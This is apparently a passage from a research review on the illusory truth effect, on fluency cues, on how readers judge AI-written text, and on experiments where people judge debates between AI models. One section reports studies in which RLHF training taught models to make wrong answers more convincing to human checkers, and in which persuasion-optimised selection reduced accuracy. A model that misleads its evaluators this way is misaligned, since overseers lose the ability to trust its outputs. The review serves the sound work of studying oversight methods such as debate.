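Most experiments repeat a claim only once, far less often than advertisers and politicians do. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. Participants rated how interesting each statement was every time it appeared. A week later, they rated the truth of the old statements and some new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

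| Times shown in the first session | Experiment 1 (51 people) | Experiment 2 (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

The first showing raised ratings the most, by 0.51 points in one experiment and 0.62 in the other. The next eight showings together added 0.42 and 0.52. Eighteen more added only 0.09, which was not statistically significant. A logarithmic curve, in which each extra showing adds less than the one before, fit the ratings better than a straight line.

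The samples were small, and the analysis includes only a little over half of the people who finished the first session. That session lasted about an hour, and bored participants may have read without much thought. Hassan and Barber suggest that this could have increased the effect.

Repetition can also backfire when readers notice a motive for it. Koch and Zerback had people read a newspaper interview in which the founder of a microcredit scheme said one, three, five or seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. Their analysis suggests that repetition directly made the claim more believable, but also made readers see an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less. An interview with an advocate resembles a debate more than a list of trivia does, so a debater who keeps restating a claim might lose some or all of the benefit of repetition.

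### Whether other cues have lasting effects

Repetition must work through memory, because a repeated statement differs from a new one only in that the person has met it before. Clear print, rhyme and concrete verbs are present when the reader judges the statement. Their effects could end once the text is gone, or they could last because people remember the judgment they made while reading.

The experiments on rhyme, word order and concrete verbs don't distinguish between these possibilities, because participants rated each claim as they read it. In the second experiment on print by Vogel and colleagues, participants rated each statement only a few seconds after it disappeared. Emily Fenn and colleagues tested a longer delay, and reported in 2013 that the effect of photographs that provide no evidence was still present after 48 hours.

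How long the effect lasts matters less when someone gives a verdict right after reading than in a long debate, where an early impression might survive several rounds of argument, or when a judge returns to a case the next day.

### Prior knowledge

In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised belief in statements about things most people know, as well as things most people don't. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition affects belief only when people don't know the answer. The researchers tested this by including false statements that most people have the knowledge to reject. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* describes the design of one of their experiments, in which 39 people judged 176 statements. Half were about things most people know, such as which ocean is the largest.

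Fazio and colleagues also compared two models of how people combine knowledge and ease. In both, K is the probability that someone retrieves the right answer from memory, F is the probability that they rely on ease and answer "true", and G is the probability that they answer "true" when guessing. If people look for knowledge first and use ease only when they find none, they will accept a false statement with probability

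(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G].

If people use ease first and turn to knowledge only when a statement doesn't feel easy, the probability is

F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G.

The two models make very different predictions about well-known facts. Suppose K is 0.9 and G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2. Both models predict that people will accept a new false statement 5% of the time. When the statement is repeated, the knowledge-first model predicts 6% and the ease-first model predicts 24%. The ease-first model fitted the 2015 data better, and Fazio and colleagues concluded that knowledge does not protect people from the effect.

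*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this conclusion. The original knowledge-first model had too many unknowns to estimate from the data, and it assumed that knowledge helps people reject false statements as often as it helps them accept true ones. In the revised version, knowledge can help less with false statements, because "Lyon is the capital of France" is a poorer reminder of the right answer than "Paris is the capital of France". With this change, the two models fit seven earlier datasets about equally well.

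The researchers then ran two experiments to distinguish between the models. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible false ones and highly implausible false ones. Repetition had the largest effect on true statements (d = 0.37), a smaller effect on plausible false ones (0.25) and the smallest on highly implausible ones (0.17). The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the ease-first model did not.

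In the second experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. For example, before judging whether a helicopter is an aircraft without an engine, some read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. The hints made people much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not significantly reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fit the data better than the other model, although both differed significantly from the data.

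Schmidt and Heck ran three further experiments. The ease-first model did better when they combined everyone's answers, but the revised knowledge-first model did better in most analyses that allowed for differences between people. It therefore remains uncertain whether people use ease or knowledge first. The experiments consistently show that repetition can still influence people who know a lot about a subject, though the 2025 results suggest that the influence is weak when a claim is plainly false.

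Existing opinions don't reliably prevent the effect either. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that repetition made claims more believable to people who held the opposite view.

### Implausible claims and questions

Psychologists disagree about whether repetition makes absurd claims more believable. In 2019, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook tested claims as implausible as "The earth is a perfect square". Hassan and Barber cite that study as evidence that the effect of repetition extends to such claims, but a reviewer in the *Peer Review File* for the new meta-analysis cites it as an exception.

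Part of the disagreement may arise because the same effect produces a smaller percentage-point change for claims that few people believe. The effect that Henderson and colleagues found with no delay would raise acceptance of a claim from 50% to 68%, but would raise acceptance of a claim that only 2% of people believe to just under 6%. A small study could easily miss the smaller change, even if repetition affected every claim equally.

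Repetition may also increase belief less when a claim first appears as a question. Ye and colleagues note that it did not reliably increase belief in headlines phrased as questions, perhaps because people remember a question without treating it as a fact. But in the second experiment by Stump and colleagues, people were still biased towards accepting the answer to a question they had read before. Phrasing a claim as a question therefore does not reliably remove the effect.

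### Judging truth from the start

The most effective simple way to reduce the illusory-truth effect is to have people consider whether a statement is true when they first read it. In studies that did this, the average effect was only 0.10, with an interval that includes zero. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* (2025) reports no effect when people focused on accuracy, whether the setting had a lot of advertising or a little.

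People who judge a statement's truth early may bring relevant knowledge to mind, which then stays linked to the statement. They may also remember their first answer and repeat it. Ye and colleagues report that the benefit of judging early seems to fade after about two days. It may also depend on knowledge, since Brashier and colleagues found in 2020 that checking facts early helped when participants knew enough to do it.

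General warnings are less dependable. In a 2020 study by Jalbert and colleagues, warning people that some statements were false reduced the effect if the warning came before the first reading, but not if it came just before the truth ratings. Ye and colleagues found no significant benefit at either point, but they could easily have missed a real one because many papers don't mention whether participants were warned.

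### Effort and payment when judging

Trying harder at the moment of judgment seems to help less. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between studies that gave people little time to judge and those that gave them more. In Henderson and colleagues' study, people who took longer over the ratings were no less affected by repetition. However, in Garcia-Marques and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, the effect shrank when people aimed for accuracy and had nothing else to remember.

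Schmidt and Heck tested the combined effect of payment and expectations about how many statements were true. In their second experiment, 208 people earned extra money for correct answers and saw their score after every 12 statements. The researchers told some of them that 30% of the statements were true and others that 70% were, and kept this figure on the screen. The third experiment, with 240 people, offered larger bonuses and used figures of 25% and 75%.

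In the ease-first model, F estimates how often repetition led people to answer "true" regardless of what they knew. When people expected most statements to be true, F was 22% in the second experiment and 26% in the third. When they expected most to be false, F fell to 5% and 8%, still reliably above zero. The revised knowledge-first model shows the same pattern. Payment did not remove the effect, but paid participants relied on repetition much less when they had reason to be suspicious.

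### A careful, paid judge

Several of these conditions resemble those faced by a person judging a debate between AI systems. The judge tries to work out what is true from the first sentence onward, and in experiments, doing this almost removed the effect, at least for a day or two. The judge also knows that one of the two answers is wrong, which is a reason for suspicion, though a weaker one than hearing that most claims are false.

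An opponent who calls a claim false may also weaken the effect of hearing it again. Feedback that a statement was false reversed the effect, but that feedback came from an experimenter whom participants had good reason to believe. A debater has a reason to deny its opponent's true claims as well as the false ones, so its objections may work more like the phrase "it is unlikely that", which brought the effect close to zero.

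Other features of a debate favour a repetition effect. Debaters repeat claims within minutes, when the effect is strongest, and the judge often lacks the knowledge to check them. Payment and effort alone are unlikely to remove the effect, since they shrink it in some experiments and leave it unchanged in others. None of these experiments tested a judge who reads two full arguments, so the effect on a debate verdict is uncertain, but it should be smaller than the shift from 50% to 68% estimated for trivia.

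### The effects compared

The table lists effect estimates for repetition and for the presentation cues from the earlier experiments. The estimates use different measures, so their sizes can be compared within a row but not always between rows.

| Effect | Original estimate | Best later estimate | Longest delay in these studies | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | d = 0.50 across 51 early studies | g = 0.37 after correction for small-study effects | Three months, with no effect remaining; one month in the registered report, with a small effect | Close to zero if people judge truth at first reading; reversed by feedback that a claim is false |
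| Clear print | d = 0.13, or 0.51 when the contrast was unexpected | 0.10 to 0.24 points on a six-point scale; no effect in two follow-up studies | A few seconds | The comparison is with very faint print |
| Rhyme | 1.14 points on a nine-point scale | 0.24 points on a seven-point scale | None | May shrink when readers focus on meaning |
| Reversed word order | 0.09 of the spread of ratings | 0.02 to 0.08 of the spread | None | Not significant in one of four experiments |
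| Concrete verbs | dz = 0.48 | dz of about 0.09 (0 to 0.18) | None | May not exist |
| Related photograph | Change in bias of 0.16 | 0.17 in lists that also had claims without photographs | 48 hours | Not detectable when people saw only one kind of item |
| Native accent | About 0.6 cm on a 14 cm line | No effect in two later studies | None | Prejudice could produce the same result |

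## Studies of how people judge AI-written text

Language models write fluent prose whether or not the content is true. If readers take fluency as a sign of truth, a model could make a false answer more believable just by wording it well. To test this, researchers need to change the style of a text while keeping its content the same, as studies of print contrast and rhyme did. Many studies instead compare AI text with human text, and the two usually differ in content too.

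In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 918 ratings from 154 people, who judged how legitimate news fragments seemed and whether a person or a machine had written them. The AI fragments came from models released in 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 2. Average legitimacy ratings for AI and human fragments did not differ significantly, and GPT-4's fragments seemed more human than those of the other models. Loth and colleagues call this a "fluency trap", but they did not measure the fragments' fluency. GPT-4 may have written more plausible stories, for example, so the results can't show whether style made a difference.

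### Rewriting what people wrote

Studies can test style more closely by having a model rewrite a person's text. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) and Gemma 3 4B (2025) each rewrite six real posts from before 2020 under four different instructions. Each of the 214 participants rated one original and three rewritten posts, without knowing that AI was involved.

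Joos and colleagues predicted that rewriting would increase trust, but the rewritten posts scored only 0.016 points higher on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.093 to 0.125). Any average benefit for posts like these is therefore probably below an eighth of a point, though six posts are a small sample.

The rewriting also changed more than style. Posts grew by 42% on average, and one instruction told the model to add a new idea. Readers trusted the posts with an added idea 0.23 points more than those rewritten under the simplest instruction, "Refine this post." That instruction changed the text least, so it is the best test of polish alone. Posts rewritten under it scored slightly but not significantly below the originals.

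In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found larger effects. In mid-2025, they had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political issues. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another version, which the writer could edit. The model either rewrote the person's full paragraph or worked only from bullet points or a number showing how strongly the person agreed with a proposal.

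Readers who knew nothing about the AI rated its versions 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative on a 100-point scale. Across 20 such ratings, the average change was 10.5 points when the model was given only a number and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph.

Two further experiments tested whether these impressions affected readers' decisions and opinions. In one, 802 readers decided how much of 20p to send to a writer, knowing that the amount would triple and that the writer could return some of it. In the other, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it.

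| Paragraphs compared | Extra money sent to AI-assisted writers | Extra change in opinion (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.56p | 1.41 points |
| AI had changed readers' impressions little | 0.58p | No significant difference |
| AI had changed readers' impressions a lot | 2.49p | 2.87 points |

The researchers sorted paragraphs by earlier readers' impressions rather than varying one feature at a time. Because informativeness changed the most, the paragraphs with the largest changes may have contained more reasons. This would fit the LinkedIn results, in which adding an idea raised trust more than polish did.

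### Readable scientific abstracts

Easy reading can also make people more confident in a text they are working on. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) had 297 people with a computing background edit abstracts for a mock conference. The abstracts described 45 papers published in 2024. Some were the original abstracts, and GPT-4o (2024) wrote the others from text extracted from the same papers, so the two versions covered the same research but their content was not identical.

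Among editors who did not know the source of their abstracts, those with AI versions rated them more readable (73.0 out of 100, compared with 67.9). They were also more confident that reviewers would accept their edited abstracts, by 2.34 points on a slider from 0 to 50.

After the researchers adjusted for readability, this difference fell to 1.25 points and was no longer statistically significant. Hazra and colleagues conclude that the direct effect of AI "largely disappears", but readability accounts for only 47% of the original difference. When they also adjusted for gender and education, the difference was 2.24 points, almost as large as at the start. Part of the link may also run the other way, with editors rating an abstract as more readable because they expected it to succeed.

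The extra confidence did not lead to more acceptances. Reviewers accepted 70.6% of the edited AI abstracts and 73.0% of the edited human ones. With 225 abstracts in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 percentage points lower for AI to 6 points higher. The reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published original, so they were judging its quality as a summary, not whether its claims were true.

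### Fluent false summaries

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested whether people believe polished but false text. The 81 participants read short summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated each one from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The false summaries presented made-up details, such as a "Hua Dynasty", in the same scholarly style as the true ones. Zhang and colleagues do not name the model that generated the summaries.

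Each person saw one summary without a label, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one with an evidence panel. The panel, which the researchers call Provenance Density, showed how many of the summary's claims had support from outside sources.

| Display | False summaries | True summaries | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
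| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

Zhang and colleagues say the unlabelled ratings confirm that readers trust fluent falsehoods as much as the truth. The difference between 6.28 and 5.78 was not significant (p = .43), but a study this small could easily have missed a real difference. Each person gave only one unlabelled rating, so if the three groups were equal in size, 54 people rated a false summary and 27 rated a true one.

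The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.63 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 points in favour of the false summaries to 0.8 points in favour of the true ones. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 1.8 points.

Researchers would need roughly 1,100 people to show that the ratings differed by no more than half a point, using the approach Henderson and colleagues took with concrete wording.

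The unlabelled summaries also differed in topic, as the false ones were about silk and matcha and the true one was about quantum computing. Readers may find claims about quantum computing harder to believe, whoever writes them.

The more basic problem is that every summary was fluent. A reader who knows little Chinese history might believe in an invented dynasty even if the prose were clumsy. Measuring the effect of fluency would have required polished and clumsy versions of the same true and false summaries. The study's best evidence for that effect is participants' comments, including one from a person who judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed".

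The evidence panel produced a large gap between readers' judgments of true and false summaries, but the researchers had set the panel by hand so that it was always right. Their automatic version did little better than chance at identifying false answers among 200 written by GPT-4o-mini. The experiment shows that readers can use reliable outside evidence when they have it, but not whether they trust fluent prose.

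### Longer explanations

People trust an AI answer more when it comes with a longer explanation, even if the explanation doesn't help them judge whether the answer is correct. In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people estimated the probability that a model's answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both in use in 2023, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o (2024) answered trivia questions.

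The researchers had the models write explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34 words. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, a typical participant would have been more confident in the correct one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the shortest ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on this ability as if it had one.

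Longer explanations therefore made readers more likely to believe an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. But length is not purely stylistic, because a longer explanation also gives more reasons. A reader could sensibly trust an answer more when the reasons are good, but these models could also write plausible justifications for wrong answers.

Participants also responded strongly to how sure the explanation sounded. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording matched the probability that the model had internally assigned to its answer, people's confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely. A phrase such as "I am not sure" can therefore be useful evidence about an answer if developers base it on the model's internal probability.

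People can also be overconfident without AI explanations. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports that people who checked claims with outside help were too confident when they were wrong, with an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were less confident with a model's explanation than with passages retrieved from other sources.

### Style in chatbot rankings

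Much larger datasets come from websites on which people compare two chatbot answers and vote for the better one. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by their votes. In August 2024, its operator, Arena, published rankings that adjust for style. The method gives each model a strength and estimates the odds of a win from

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + w × (style of A − style of B).

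Here, style means an answer's length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. Each feature has its own weight w, estimated from the votes. With this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In April 2025, Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji and emotional tone to the features.

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 votes on answers from 116 models. The votes come from Compar:IA, a similar site backed by the French government. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were the features most consistently linked with winning, after controlling for other features of style.

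All of these results are observational. A better model may also write longer and better organised answers, and adjusting for style would then underrate it. Arena makes a similar point about emotional tone. Votes also measure preference, and someone can like an answer's layout without believing what it says.

### Training on human approval

Preferences for style matter more once developers train models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate answers. Developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict these preferences, then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

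*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes how training a language model on human ratings can exaggerate the raters' preferences. One language model was trained with a reward model based on English ratings, which favoured longer answers. It then wrote answers far longer than those the reward model had learned from, and used more headings, lists and bold text. Training with a reward model based on ratings in several languages made answers slightly shorter, so the result depends on what the raters like.

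*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could make a model's wrong answers more convincing. People had 3 to 10 minutes to check a model's answers to reading questions or its solutions to programming problems. For the reading questions, the training reward came from Chatbot Arena votes. Training did not make the models better at either task, but it raised the rate at which people approved wrong answers by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs.

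Training can change an answer's arguments as well as its style, so these figures do not show how much style contributed. Later researchers explicitly trained models to persuade and measured how this affected accuracy.

### What makes AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with language models, including versions of Llama 3, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. In most conversations, the model tried to change the person's opinion on one of 707 issues. The researchers measured agreement on a 100-point scale and compared it with that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

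Each model followed one of eight instructions. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, while those told to present facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points, or 27% more. Telling models to reframe the issue in terms of the person's moral values worked less well than telling them simply to be persuasive.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variability in persuasion between the experimental conditions, and 75% among models that had only their developers' own training. These percentages describe differences between conditions, so they do not mean that facts produced 44% of the change in opinion. The researchers also did not vary the number of claims on its own, and conversations with more claims may have differed in other ways.

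The extra claims were often inaccurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But false claims did not seem to persuade people more than true ones. Llama 3.1 405B made more false claims when told to make up information, but it did not become more persuasive. Persuasion depended on having plenty of apparent evidence, and these conversations included no opponent to challenge it.

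Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

The selected replies added only 1.15 claims per conversation. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points of persuasion, so the added claims would account for roughly 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest must have come from something else, such as stronger arguments or better wording. The experiment doesn't separate these, so presentation may have had an effect.

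### Distrust of AI text

Readers may also trust a text less when they learn that AI wrote it. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, showed 261 Japanese readers a selection from 18 texts written by GPT-4o (2024), including letters, a news report and a poem. Readers rated the supposed author, were told that AI had written or edited a given share of the text, from 0% to 100%, and then rated the author again.

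Readers' trust in the author fell further when they were told that more of the text was AI-written, although the words had not changed. The drop was larger for personal messages, such as a letter to a friend in hospital, than for factual descriptions. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant. Readers were asked for a second rating straight after the disclosure, which may have suggested that the researchers expected a change and so exaggerated the drop.

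Those ratings were of authors, not claims. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Altay and Gilardi in which people judged news headlines less accurate when they were labeled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or written by a person. A 2024 study by Li and Yang found no significant overall effect of labels on health content. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, true summaries scored higher with the AI banner than without it, though the topics differed.

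Without labels, participants in the LinkedIn study identified only 43% of the rewritten posts as AI-altered. Telling the model not to sound like AI did not make its posts harder to identify. Participants identified 45% of those posts, compared with 39% of the posts rewritten with the simplest instruction.

Participants who said they had judged posts by whether the writing sounded like AI tended to rate the rewritten posts below the human ones. The correlation was weak (about −0.18), and the researchers did not vary suspicion experimentally. Even so, polish may have raised some readers' ratings and lowered others', leaving an average effect close to zero.

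### When good writing costs almost nothing

Good writing used to take time and skill, so readers could learn something about the writer from it. Economists call this a costly signal. Suppose a carefully tailored job application raises an applicant's expected earnings by $5, and writing it takes $3 worth of a good programmer's time but $9 worth of a weaker programmer's. Only the good programmer will write one, so employers can treat it as a sign of ability. If AI cuts the cost to a few cents for both, both will send one, and employers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

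Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models were common, making an application more tailored by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who sent more tailored applications were also more likely to complete the job successfully. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted successful completion, and employers valued it much less.

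Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without informative applications. Employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are based on the assumption that applications lose all their value as a signal, so they don't measure what has happened since.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied cover letters on the same website. After the website introduced an AI writing tool, the correlation between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. Employers relied more on workers' job histories than they had before.

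Tailoring a letter is different from making it easy to read, but ease can lose its value in the same way. In the earlier calculation, polishing false claims removed the cue validity of ease. The correlation fell immediately, so employers probably reacted to the tool itself rather than learning from a series of bad hires. Yet people can still trust a text's style when they know a machine wrote it. Steyvers and colleagues' participants knew that they were judging a model's answers, but they still put more trust in the longer explanations. Most of them knew little about the subject and had only the explanation to go on, whereas employers could turn to job histories.

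## Experiments in which people judge debates between AI systems

In most experiments with human judges, people became more accurate after reading a debate, but the wrong side still won between 12% and 42% of the time. These experiments tested whether debate works, so they offer only indirect evidence about the effects of presentation.

### Unfamiliar science

In the most recent experiment, by Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The debates were about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. For each development, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false, of similar length and detail. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

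Participants chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. They could not question the debaters and were told not to look anything up, so they had to judge the debate without checking its facts.

Of the 92 people in this group, 23 changed their answer, 19 to the true statement and 4 to the false one. The other 35 wrong verdicts came from people who had picked the false statement before reading anything, and whom the debater defending the true statement failed to persuade. The debater defending the false statement rarely talked anyone out of the right answer.

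About half of these judges started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, and the other judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 70%.

Two further groups, of 127 and 105 people, also read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with others. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% (95% confidence interval about 53% to 64%). This gain of about 10 percentage points is smaller than the 16 points in the first group alone. But the larger sample gives better evidence that judges did better than guessing, because the interval for the 92 people in the first group, 48% to 68%, includes 50%.

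Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy and use it as a comparison for debate. Accuracy went from 51% to 49%, but average confidence in their answers rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. In the debate group, confidence rose from 58 to 68.

### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject people already had strong opinions about. They used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o (2024) debated over three rounds whether a claim was true or false. The judges could question either debater but could not read the sources the debaters cited.

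Some of the 51 judges held mainstream views about the pandemic, and the rest were sceptical of vaccines and masks. Across 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups improved by about seven percentage points.

With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to a single adviser or a debate. They first had 68 people work with a single adviser, then picked 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more careful than the group as a whole, which could account for some of debate's advantage.

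The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change. Across the two subjects, people's verdicts were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser.

### The effect of an opponent

Rahman and Carro report enough data to calculate how often each side changed a judge's mind. The first row below covers only sessions in which the adviser argued against the judge's initial answer.

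| Arrangement | Judges who started right and ended wrong | Judges who started wrong and ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman, single adviser who disagreed with the judge | 51% | 75% |
| Rahman, debate | 15% | 45% |
| Carro, debate (all 324 people) | 16% | 35% |

An unopposed adviser arguing for the wrong answer persuaded half of the judges who had started with the right one. In a debate, only about one in seven gave up the right answer. Judges who started with the wrong answer were also less likely to switch in a debate, but the difference was smaller. Having an opponent therefore seems to weaken bad arguments more than good ones, although the selection of judges may have widened the gap.

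This protection matters because people who have little confidence in their initial answer can find a wrong AI adviser as convincing as a right one, according to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). An opponent in a debate supplies both counter-evidence and equally good writing, so the figures in the table can't show which of the two protected the judges.

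### Earlier debates about hidden stories

In the first experiments in this line of research, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave readers short arguments, written by people, for the right and wrong answers to hard questions about a story. The readers could also skim the story within a time limit. Neither one nor two turns of argument made readers more accurate.

A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge altogether and let the debates run longer. This time debate helped when the debaters were people, but not when they were AI models. Michael and a co-author judged 36 of the debates between people and got every one right. They thought the other judges could easily have avoided many of their mistakes by being more careful.

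*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then reported good results with AI debaters. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, and concerned science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo (2023) argued for three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn. For each turn, the system generated 16 candidate arguments, and another model picked the one it predicted the judge would find most persuasive. In the final test, 21 trained judges answered 47 questions. Letting the judge ask questions between rounds made no difference to accuracy.

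| Experiment | Debaters | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate | Wrong side won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael | People | 74% (single adviser) | 84% | 16% |
| Khan | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% (unaided), 78% (single adviser) | 88% | 12% |
| Rahman | GPT-4o | 63% (same judges beforehand) | 70% | 30% |
| Carro, first group | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% (same judges beforehand) | 58% | 42% |

The newest model took part in the debates with the most wrong verdicts, but this doesn't mean that better models are worse debaters, because the experiments differed in other ways. Khan and colleagues chose questions on which everyone who had read the story without a time limit agreed on the answer. Their judges had weeks of practice, while each of Carro's judges saw one debate. Debaters arguing about the stories could also give judges evidence that the judges had reason to trust, which Carro's debaters could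 not.

### Quotations the judge could trust

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a debater could mark a passage as a quotation from the story. A program labelled the quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations.

Labeling exact quotations limits how much a debater's style can influence the judge. A debater can't make a quotation smoother or more vivid without losing the label, and an invented passage won't receive one, however well it reads. The opponent can quote from the same story, so a judge who distrusts both debaters still has some reliable text to compare.

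The program confirms only that the quoted words appear in the story, though. A debater can still pick a misleading passage, end a quotation just before a sentence that changes its meaning, or give an explanation that sounds natural but is wrong. The judge has to decide what the quotation shows, and style could affect that decision.

The citations in Rahman's debates offered much less protection. The researchers gave the debaters web pages, some of which contained misinformation supporting the false version of each claim. Since the judges couldn't read the pages, a citation of a bad source could look much like a citation of a good one. A citation is close to being a presentation cue when both sides can produce it equally easily and the judge can't check it.

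Carro's judges had no verified evidence. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and that the ban held back an existing market. The debater defending it cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, and an American ban from 1973. The other debater denied that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

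That neat line would be a fair point if its premise were true, but a judge who has never heard of Concorde can't tell that the premise is false. Khan and colleagues foresaw this problem, warning that without verified quotations a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is correct. The truthful debater also made its case easier to attack, because by its own dates the ban came three years before the service it supposedly restricted.

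### Persuasive debaters and correct answers

If persuasive skill helped both sides equally, training debaters to win would not make judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues tested this in a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four AI models with different amounts of selection and revision of their arguments. They rated the debaters with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rank players, and gave each debater separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. The chance that the correct side wins is then

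P(correct side wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((I − C)/400)),

where C is the rating of the debater defending the correct answer, for correct answers, and I is its opponent's rating for incorrect ones. If C is 100 points higher than I, the correct side should win 64% of the time.

Debaters did better when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. The researchers then had copies of the same model debate each other on new questions, and judges were more accurate when the model was more persuasive. With single advisers, however, selecting for persuasive arguments helped those with the wrong answer more than those with the right one, and judges became less accurate.

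GPT-4-Turbo judged the main tournament, so these ratings measure how persuasive the debaters were to an AI model. Khan and colleagues also had people judge debates between highly persuasive models, with good results (see the table above), but they compared debate with other arrangements, not more persuasive debaters with less persuasive ones.

The tournament provides some evidence about style. The selection step could have favoured better quotations, clearer reasoning or smoother prose. If it had favoured only polish that persuades regardless of content, both sides should have gained about equally and accuracy should have stayed the same. Accuracy rose, so at least part of the improvement probably came from something easier to find on the correct side, such as a passage that supports the answer.

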